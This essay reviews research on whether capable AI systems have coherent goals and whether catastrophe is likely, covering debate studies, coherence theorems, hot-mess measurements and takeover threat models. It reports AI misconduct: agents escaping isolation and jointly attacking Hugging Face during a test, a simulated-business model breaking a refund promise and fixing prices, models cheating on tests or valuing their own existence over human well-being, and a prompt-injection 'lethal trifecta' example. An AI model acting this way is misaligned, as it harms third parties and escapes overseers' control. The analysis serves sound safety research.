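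Many reported advantages of teams of agents come from having several attempts at a question. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also make several attempts. One of the studies tested debate between five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single attempt averaged 67.0%, and debate raised this to 71.5%. But taking the most common of the five agents' answers before they debated gave 74.7%, so the debate itself made the results worse.

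Discussion can hurt because agents also talk one another out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that average accuracy then falls whenever it starts above

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose that in each round of debate, an agent with a wrong answer has a 20% chance (*a*) of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance (*b*) of switching to a wrong one. Debate then raises accuracy if it starts below 67% and lowers it if it starts above. Agents that start at 50% accuracy rise to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. The formula is a simplification, because real agents are more likely to change their minds when many others disagree, but it shows why debate might help weak models and harm strong ones.

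Dividing the work into roles or subgoals has not reliably helped either. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With the same number of model calls, the team was ahead by 1.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error. With two to three times as much computing, the team only tied with the single agent. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct, splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but hurt GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

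These results are good evidence that adding agents doesn't automatically add ability. They are weaker evidence against the patchwork hypothesis, which is about agents with different skills, because most of the comparisons used several copies of one model, and Kim and colleagues gave every system the same tools. For example, connecting a chatbot to a chess engine immediately gives it the engine's strength at chess, which no amount of debate between copies of the chatbot would do.

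Tomašev and colleagues suggest identifying a network as a patchwork AGI if, across a wide enough range of fields, it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone. A fair test would also give the strongest member the same tools and computing power as the network. If that model did equally well, it would already have the general ability, and the network would mainly make it cheaper to use. If the network did much better, tests of its individual members would have underestimated what they could do together.

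## When a set of abilities amounts to an agent with goals

A system that can do most intellectual work, whether it is one model or a network of specialists, need not have any goals of its own. An agent chooses actions towards a goal, but that goal may come from whoever assigned the task and last only until the task is done. Many predictions about advanced AI assume that capable systems will have a stronger property, goal coherence, meaning that their choices fit one stable set of goals. Some people expect systems to become coherent almost automatically as they become more capable, while others suspect that more capable systems are less coherent.

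### Three meanings of coherence

Researchers use "coherence" for at least three properties, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Fourati uses it for balance, the absence of very weak abilities. People who build agents often use it for persistence, the ability to stay on one task for a long time without losing track of it. Decision theorists use it for preferences that don't contradict one another, which is the meaning closest to goal coherence.

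A system can have persistence without goal coherence. Suppose a company asks an agent to find it a new office. The agent works for two weeks, keeps its notes in order, chases late replies from landlords and signs a lease on time. But according to its log, it preferred a cheap office to a bright one, the bright one to one near the station, and the one near the station to the cheap one. Nothing in its instructions explains this. No ranking of the three offices fits all three choices, and the office it leased depended on the order in which it compared them.

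### The money pump

According to a well-known argument, a capable agent would not stay like this, because someone could exploit it. Suppose one landlord owns all three offices and charges £100 to switch a reservation. The agent has reserved the office near the station, and would pay £100 to switch from any office to one it prefers.

| Offer | Agent's preference | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the station office for the bright one | Bright over station | £100 |
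| Swap the bright office for the cheap one | Cheap over bright | £200 |
| Swap the cheap office for the station one | Station over cheap | £300 |

The agent now has the reservation it started with and is £300 poorer. The landlord can repeat the offers until the agent runs out of money, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

The pump would not work on an agent with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the higher one. In this example the numbers would have to satisfy

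U(cheap) > U(bright) > U(station) > U(cheap),

which is impossible. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can compare options by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they meet four conditions:

- completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
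- transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A;
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument about AI that people have built on this, in order to attack it:

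1. An agent that doesn't fit the pattern is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore their behaviour will fit the pattern of maximising expected utility.

The simple pump supports this argument less than it seems to, because it only works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that if it takes the cheap office, it will then pay to swap it for the one near the station. It prefers the bright office to the one near the station, so it makes the first trade and stops. It has paid £100 for an office it prefers to its original one, although its preferences are still circular. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that know every trade in advance, and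 a 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson has one for each of the four conditions.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that even if the conclusion is true, we can predict almost nothing from it about how an AI will behave. For example, we can invent a utility function for a robot that only twitches, giving one point to whatever the robot does at each moment and none to anything else it could have done. The robot maximises this function perfectly, but it has no goal in any ordinary sense. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

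The same trick would excuse the agent that lost £300, since it might value trading in circles more than the money. The money pump reveals a mistake only if we already know that the agent cares about which office it gets and how much it pays, not how it got there.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021) also argued against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She holds that an inconsistent system is under some pressure to become more consistent, even if logic alone does not guarantee that it will.

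Training may supply the premise Shah says is missing. Developers usually reward an agent for results, such as a program that passes its tests, and an agent that uses up its budget repeatedly doing and undoing the same steps will earn less reward. Reinforcement learning should therefore discourage circular trades, at least in situations like those in training. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to pursue outcomes, but it depends on how companies train their models, so experiments have to establish how far it holds. It is a weaker reason to expect an agent to pursue the same outcomes in every task, because developers reward different results in different tasks.

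### Thornley's objection

Thornley disputes the first premise. He went through the "coherence theorems" that people often cite as proof of it and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Other results show that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money on a set of bets, but they place no limits on its preferences.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose you can choose between two pots that each contain ten dollars. You are indifferent, and an extra dollar in either pot would make you prefer that one. Now suppose the choice is between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You might have no preference, even if a dollar were added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent that has one cannot be an expected-utility maximiser.

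There is a money pump for gaps too. An agent that owns the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer what it has. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as it knows what trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has no circular preferences. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't work against such an agent either.

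One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness and must consider other ways of showing that an agent could lose money. Thornley has shown that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid exploitation, which is enough to defeat a proof that it must be a utility maximiser. He hasn't shown that advanced agents will have such gaps. His policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. A model that forgets everything when a run ends could follow the policy within a run, but would need a record of its earlier choices to follow it across runs.

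### Grace's weaker forms of agency

Even if there is pressure towards consistency, it may make systems only slightly more consistent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a system can make an outcome more likely in many situations without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She calls such systems pseudo-agents. All real agents, including people, are pseudo-agents, because perfect utility maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation.

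Pseudo-agents differ widely in the range of actions they take to achieve a goal. To keep a room at 68 degrees, an ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, and a more sophisticated one might also open the windows. For the same goal, a system much closer to a utility maximiser would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire.

Grace thinks many useful systems could be less like maximisers than people are. Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as one that makes it move north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot reliably makes the house tidier, but it doesn't look for new ways to do so. It also never tries to become more consistent, because none of its rules leads it to. A more sophisticated system might make plans to increase Walmart's profits without trying to control everything that could affect them, because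 it only behaves as a person with that job would.

A system that does try to correct itself might fail. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, which contradicts its new view that bananas, oranges and pears are equally good. Grace suspects that corrections like this are rarer than ones that help, but she is not sure.

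She also doubts that customers want strict maximisers. An agent that can work out how to achieve a goal saves its user effort, but one that pursues the goal too single-mindedly may cause damaging side effects. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in ways nobody foresaw.

In 2022 Grace could imagine an economy in which customers mainly wanted systems like GPT, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Since then, AI companies have worked hard to build agents that can act for hours without supervision. These companies are selling persistence, but a customer who wants an agent to stay on a task all day has no obvious need for it to have the same goals the next day.

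### Consistency in what models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how consistent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the team asked each question in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

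They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability on the bell curve. For example, if *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has an average utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. If the formula predicts choices that the team left out when fitting it, a single ranking probably lies behind them.

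Larger models made more decisive choices, utilities explained their choices better, and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with 25% expected from random choice, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have developed value systems, some of them disturbing. They report that in some cases a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

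This is good evidence that large models' answers are not haphazard, but much weaker evidence that the models have goals. A program that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never make circular choices, but it would not have values. Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied stated preferences, and a model could consistently rank a pet parrot against other outcomes without ever trying to obtain one.

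A model with a low rate of circles could also still be exploited, because a money pump needs only one. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 0.5% would imply about 100,000 circles. Thornley's argument also raises a problem for Mazeika and colleagues, who treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" will choose something even if it has a preferential gap. To detect a gap, they would need to improve one option slightly and see whether that settled the choice.

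### The hot-mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, proposes in his "hot mess theory of intelligence" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He observes that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He also argues that a more complex system should be harder to confine to a single goal.

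To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals and other organisms, famous people, organisations and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, and none knew the hypothesis. The organisms, organisations and AI models that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence, but the volunteers disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein describes the survey as a pilot and acknowledges that intelligent behaviour may look incoherent only because observers don't understand the plan behind it.

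He also points out that a system could become more effective while becoming less coherent. In an invented example, one system has a capability of 10 and applies 80% of it coherently, while another has a capability of 100 and applies 30% of it coherently. Their effective capabilities are 8 and 30. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment.

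### Splitting errors into consistent and random parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested a version of the hypothesis by measurement. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average:

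error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and four models each answer it four times (all figures invented):

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
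| D | 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

Model A is consistently wrong, as we would expect from a system that pursued the wrong goal. Model B's errors are equally large but follow no pattern. The team used versions of this split between consistent and patternless errors that suit multiple-choice questions and programming tasks.

In every model the team tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, errors were more random when the work was longer. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random. The same was true of programming attempts that took more actions. One possible explanation is that longer arguments can make more of the available answers seem plausible, in which case the effect would come partly from the questions.

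The results for model size were mixed. In tests of Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the team trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to stick to it over many steps. The team expects future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

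In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM argues that these results can't support that forecast. In another family of models, Gemma 3, errors became more consistent as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions. He also notes that the small models in the artificial task lacked skill and were not pursuing a wrong goal. His most important criticism is that error-incoherence is a share of the error, however large or small the error is. Model D in the table is almost perfect and still scores 100%, so an extremely capable system with a dangerous goal could score 100% too.

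A reply from the paper's side accepted some of this criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for advanced AI. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

Error-incoherence is therefore a different property from goal coherence. An archer with shaky hands can aim at one target and still miss in every direction, while a model that always answers "B" makes consistent errors without having a goal. The results on longer tasks are better evidence about persistence, because they suggest that models become less predictable the longer they work. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks for which they believed developers had trained the models towards the right objective. They worry that where developers reward the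 wrong thing, consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve.

### Simulated businesses

Persistence is easier to observe when an agent has one job for a long time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is simple, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't explain them.

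More recent models are far better at this. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a simulated year. It made more money than earlier models. It also promised a customer a refund that it never paid and agreed on prices with competitors.

Claude Opus 4.6 evidently kept to one objective for the whole simulated year, even when that meant being dishonest. But Andon Labs had given it that objective. To find out whether the model had a lasting goal of making money, someone would have to give it a job in which money was irrelevant and see whether it still tried to make some.

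### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Poor security doesn't explain why so many agents worked towards the same end, though it may explain how they got out, as Gebru and Bender argue about the year's hacking incidents in general.

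A goal shared by many agents is not necessarily a lasting one. Seven hundred students sitting the same exam may all try to find out how the examiner awards marks, then lose interest the next day. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked. That motive came from the test, so the simplest explanation is that the agents were pursuing one task and took it much too far.

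The incident is still evidence against the idea that today's agents are like Grace's tidying robot. That robot would never find a strange new way to tidy a house, but these agents found a way to reach their objective that OpenAI had not intended, and they worked together to carry it out. They were therefore much closer to the utility-maximising end of her range, at least during the test.

A model might also learn a general tendency to seek high scores, which falls between a lasting goal and a goal limited to one task. Reinforcement learning could teach this tendency because it always rewards a model for satisfying some scoring process, whatever the task. The tendency would reappear in every new task with a score, even if the model remembered nothing from earlier runs, because training would have built it into the model. It would also help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's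 tests. The July incident doesn't show whether this explanation or the simpler one is correct, because all the agents were taking a test. If similar agents looked for a hidden scoring program during ordinary work that nobody was scoring, that would be evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

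## Whether the evidence weakens or supports concern about catastrophe

In this debate, catastrophe usually means the deaths of millions of people or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. AI might lead to one through an agent with lasting goals of its own, but also through a criminal with a powerful tool or many unsupervised agents. People on both sides argue from the same record of successes and failures, and they disagree mainly about a few factual premises.

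Arguments about catastrophe also differ in what they are meant to show. An argument might show that catastrophe is unlikely soon, that AI will never cause one, or only that one type of system won't. For example, proving that language models could not plan a seizure of power would not rule out that a different design built in 2040 could. We also couldn't infer how likely a seizure is next year from a proof that one is possible in principle.

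### Growth within a narrow domain

When GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, Nafeez Ahmed, in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, argued that AI's progress gave little reason to fear a system beyond human control. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI's capabilities are growing exponentially, but only within an extremely narrow domain.
2. Human intelligence depends on abduction, which means guessing at an explanation for something and then testing the guess.
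3. Today's AI learns by induction, or generalising from examples, and no amount of induction adds up to abduction.
4. Therefore more growth of the same kind will not produce general intelligence, and without general intelligence AI will not escape our control.

Premises 2 and 3 come from the machine-learning engineer Erik Larson, who adds that nobody knows how abduction works in people or how to recreate it in a machine. Ahmed does think AI is dangerous in another way, because governments and companies might use it to manipulate information on a scale that could derail civilisation.

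The lack of a theory matters less than Larson suggests. Engineers need a theory of an ability to program it by hand, but training can produce abilities that nobody fully understands, as it did with translation. Ahmed could reply that a model which seems to explain something new is only rearranging explanations people already wrote. So the argument depends on whether a trained model can form and test hypotheses about something that nobody has explained to it. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to predict the guards in a maze game and to check its predictions. These programs look like abduction on a small scale, in a world with fixed rules and quick feedback. They count against premise 3, but they don't show that a model could do the same for a disease or a recession.

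Ahmed's forecasts have done worse. He wrote that the technology behind chatbots was already peaking and that OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation, but GPT-5 came out in 2025. Premise 1 is still partly true, since recent gains are largest in work whose results a program can check. But that work now includes software, hacking and much of mathematics, so "extremely narrow" is no longer a fair description.

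People who are worried treat the same record as a minimum of what AI can do. They reason that if a model has done something once, and did not find the answer in its training text, then it can do it, however badly it does at other things. A system that succeeds one time in twenty would be a poor employee, but an attacker can keep trying, and a hundred independent tries at those odds will almost certainly include a success. Low reliability is therefore much less reassuring when the concern is an attack on a computer network.

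This argument depends on whether success in tests carries over to real targets. It has in hacking, where OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. The minimum also spreads quickly to other models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are generally sceptical of predictions of catastrophe, estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. But a minimum level of hacking ability does not establish a minimum for any other ability, so the argument is a better reason to worry about computer attacks than about people losing control of everything.

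### Danger without general intelligence

The 2025 paper *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* argues that "general intelligence" does not refer to anything definite, so claims that AGI will cause human extinction have no definite basis.

The paper is largely right that the term AGI is vague, as the disagreement over whether Astra is AGI showed. But a danger can be real even if the usual word for it is vague. Botanists have no definition of a weed, yet a farmer can still lose a crop to bindweed. The paper's conclusion follows only if nobody can state the worry without the term AGI.

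The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did state it without the term, in a 2021 report on AI that seeks power. He was concerned about systems that meet three conditions:

- they beat the best people at certain tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion;
- they make plans to reach objectives, and carry them out;
- they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by having power over people.

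A system could meet all of these conditions and still be unable to do most intellectual work, such as editing a novel or choosing a birthday present.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for planning, since agents now complete some software tasks that would take a person a week. On the first condition, the best systems rival specialists at parts of mathematics and hacking, but there is less evidence that they can outdo the best generals or politicians. The evidence for the third condition is thinner. In a simulated vending machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed prices with its competitors, so it could evidently recognise an advantage and take it, but it may not be able to do so in a setting as complex as government.

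Meeting Carlsmith's conditions would not by itself make a system dangerous. He also had to argue that such systems might seek power in ways nobody intended, and no experiment so far has established that today's models have goals that outlast a task. So his conditions defeat the argument from vocabulary but do not show that catastrophe is likely. Restating the worry in terms of these conditions also helps sceptics a little, because each ability then needs its own evidence. A forecast that "AGI" will arrive in 2027 and take over leaves out most of what they would want to check.

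If a person supplies the intention, the system needs even less, though how much less depends on the kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone planning a biological attack would also have to obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to write down. A model that answered every biology question correctly would supply only part of what the attacker needs. A computer attack takes place entirely in software, so a single strong ability provides much more of what is needed. Even there, the damage has so far been limited. 80,000 Hours considers losing control of AI the world's most pressing problem, but its *'Warning shots' for AI* acknowledges that recent incidents have not done significant damage.

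### Tools in place of agents

Some people find Drexler's model of AI services reassuring because they conclude from it that nobody needs to build a single agent with wide-ranging goals if a collection of bounded services can translate, design products and do research. But companies build many things that nobody needs, so they might build such an agent anyway. Drexler himself did not dismiss the worry about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated".

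In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern replies to an earlier version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the driver the best one and leaves the driving to her. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so they could keep the calculation and leave the action to people. He thought such a system would be extremely useful and would have no reason to trick anyone.

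Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to win anyway. The first is economic. If a person's share of the time a process takes is *h*, then making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of only

1/*h*.

For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. As the software improves, the overseer accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the firm gains more by removing her. The overseer can also become the main source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, many wins came from errors by the human opponent, including mouse slips.

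Gwern's second reason is that agents will also be better at finding answers. A system that can act can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. His short proof is that an agent can always choose to only report an answer, so it can do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

The proof compares performance and leaves out the harm caused by mistakes. A bank that has to pay for its software's mistakes might prefer a slightly worse program that cannot move money. Many of the actions on Gwern's list are also harmless. For example, a program that picks its own training examples need not be pursuing any goal in the outside world. There are also many levels of autonomy between giving advice and having complete freedom. Trading programs buy and sell without human approval, but firms limit what they can trade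 and how much they can lose.

This all depends on whether buyers will pay to remove the person who approves each step. In software, they clearly do. *Aren't AIs just tools*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, notes that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want it. Gwern's account of learning is a weaker fit for the language models inside these products. They gained most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action, and developers added agency afterwards with reinforcement learning and a harness.

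Gwern was right that tools would become agents, at least where mistakes are easy to undo. There is much less evidence for his claim that agents "want more agency". Customers are buying systems that work all day on an assigned job, and they gain nothing from one that tries to expand the job.

Keeping a person in charge of the decision may not protect as much as Karnofsky hoped. A manager who approves 300 recommendations a day has little control over any of them. People also check a tool less as they come to trust it, and a summary can leave out the one drawback that mattered.

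### Bounded specialists and groups

Developers could also let systems act but limit what each one can do. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose building AI from many agents, each with a restricted job, tools and information. They argue that such agents are easier to oversee. Testers know what an agent with one job should receive and return, and an agent with few abilities is less able to scheme. Monitors can also read the messages agents send one another, while a large model's internal workings are still hard to interpret.

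Their example of an office assistant shows how this could work. Suppose a single agent can read private files, read web pages written by strangers and send messages outside the company. A malicious page could contain instructions to send the files to a thief, and the agent might obey although nobody at the company wanted that. This risky combination is called the "lethal trifecta". If the company instead gives each permission to a different agent and checks what passes between them, no agent can make the mistake alone.

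Hyland and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. An orchestrator has to assign the work, and if it can see and do everything, it recreates the powerful single system one level higher. They would restrict orchestrators too, or have several check one another. A harder problem is that useful and dangerous skills are often the same. The planning ability that helps a firm prepare a merger would also help someone prepare a fraud. They reply that developers can separate knowledge from authority even when they can't separate useful skills from dangerous ones, for example by letting an agent propose a payment but not approve it.

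The proposal by Hyland and colleagues can make AI safer only if its limits hold in practice. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents communicated even though they should have been isolated. This was a failure of one essential part of the proposal, keeping communication to monitored channels. It was not a test of the whole proposal, because the agents were not the bounded specialists that Hyland and colleagues have in mind.

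Limits also have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues found that dividing a task among agents often made the results worse when each step depended on the last. Hyland and colleagues accept some loss of general capability for a given amount of computing and believe the tradeoff is worthwhile, but a company that is behind its competitors may disagree. Hyland and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents now spreading through the economy were never designed to have such limits.

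Tomašev and colleagues see groups of limited agents as a possible source of danger, because a group can itself be an agent with aims that differ from its members' aims. A company, for example, can pursue a policy that none of its employees would have chosen. AI agents might form such groups more easily than people do. They can exchange messages very quickly, they may be copies of one model, and one coordinator can deal with all of them directly instead of through layers of managers. Safety tests that examine one agent at a time could miss aims that belong only to the group.

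In experiments, teams of agents did no better on average than single agents, which seems to weaken concern about catastrophe. But those experiments measured accuracy on office work and exam questions. A group can be dangerous without being wiser than its members if it makes thousands of attempts at once and shares whatever works. The most important question is therefore whether agents would adopt a common aim without being told to cooperate.

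Hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in July, which is good evidence that copies of similar models with similar assignments can do so. It is much weaker evidence about the networks that Tomašev and colleagues describe, where agents for a bank, a hospital and a shop would all have different instructions. There is less reason to expect those agents to pursue the same goal.

### Weak links in a takeover

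A takeover would be a very long task, and the longer a task is, the more likely it is to require something the system does badly. A system with uneven abilities might write excellent malicious software but fail to hire a reliable courier. If the plan required even one step that the system could almost never do, it would almost certainly fail.

This argument assumes that a failure ends the attempt. Suppose instead that the system can try a step again unless somebody notices the failure and stops it. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and people notice a failed try with probability *d*, the system eventually gets past the step with probability

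*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

The table shows the result for a system that has only a 10% chance of success per try at each required task.

| Chance that people notice a failed try (all figures invented) | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 42% |
| 10% | 53% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 18% | about 1 in 25 million |
| 100% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

A clumsy system could therefore succeed against people who seldom notice its mistakes, but would have almost no chance against people who usually do. The formula assumes that each try is independent and that the system has some chance of success. Repetition won't help a system that cannot do a step at all, though it might find someone else to do it. *Aren't AIs just tools* mentions an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

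The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence that AI agents can break into a company's systems even when most of their attempts fail. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July. Most attempts failed, but the agents still gained administrative access to internal systems. Detection eventually protected the company, and it came partly from AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its monitoring system used language models to pick out real signs of an attack from the daily noise.

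Someone trying to take power from governments would probably find it harder than a hacker does to hide failures, because a failed bribe or weapons purchase leaves a witness. This is a good reason to think a takeover by present systems is unlikely, but a weaker reason to feel safe about a later system with fewer weaknesses.

A system can also improve suddenly when developers fix one weakness. If a plan requires ten abilities, and the system has a 95% chance of success with nine of them and a 5% chance with the tenth, its overall chance is about 3%. Raising the tenth to 95% lifts the overall chance to about 60%. An observer who tracked only completed plans would have seen little progress until then. But if two abilities had started at 5%, fixing one would have raised the overall chance only from about 0.2% to 3%.

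The size of the jump therefore depends on how many serious weaknesses remain. Some repairs have had large effects. For example, better memory nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games. But current systems appear to have several serious weaknesses, including that they keep little of what they learn on a job and often fail to notice that their own work is poor. Fixing their memory would probably make them much better at many tasks without making them good at every task a takeover requires. However, a single change in training might remove more than one weakness, so it would be a mistake to count on them disappearing one at a time.

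### Institutions and access

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* offers an alternative to viewing AI as a potential superintelligence. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces the main disagreement to one of the essay's diagrams. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will inevitably be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor add a step between capability and power, because power also requires access, money and authority. People decide whether to grant these, so safety depends largely on institutions.

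Velikov, in *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises their list of controls, which includes audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege (giving a system only the access its job requires). They also expect institutions to have time to adapt. In his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes how new methods become products, reach early users, and finally lead organisations to change how they work, with delays at every stage.

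But criminals don't wait for organisations to change. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, and for deliberate misuse they rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack and recover. Their main precedent is programs that search software for flaws. These have been far better at this than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

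They prefer resilience to restrictions on who can have powerful models. Restrictions on nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, while AI has no comparable bottleneck. If a country depended on restrictions alone, a cheaper way to train models could remove its protection all at once.

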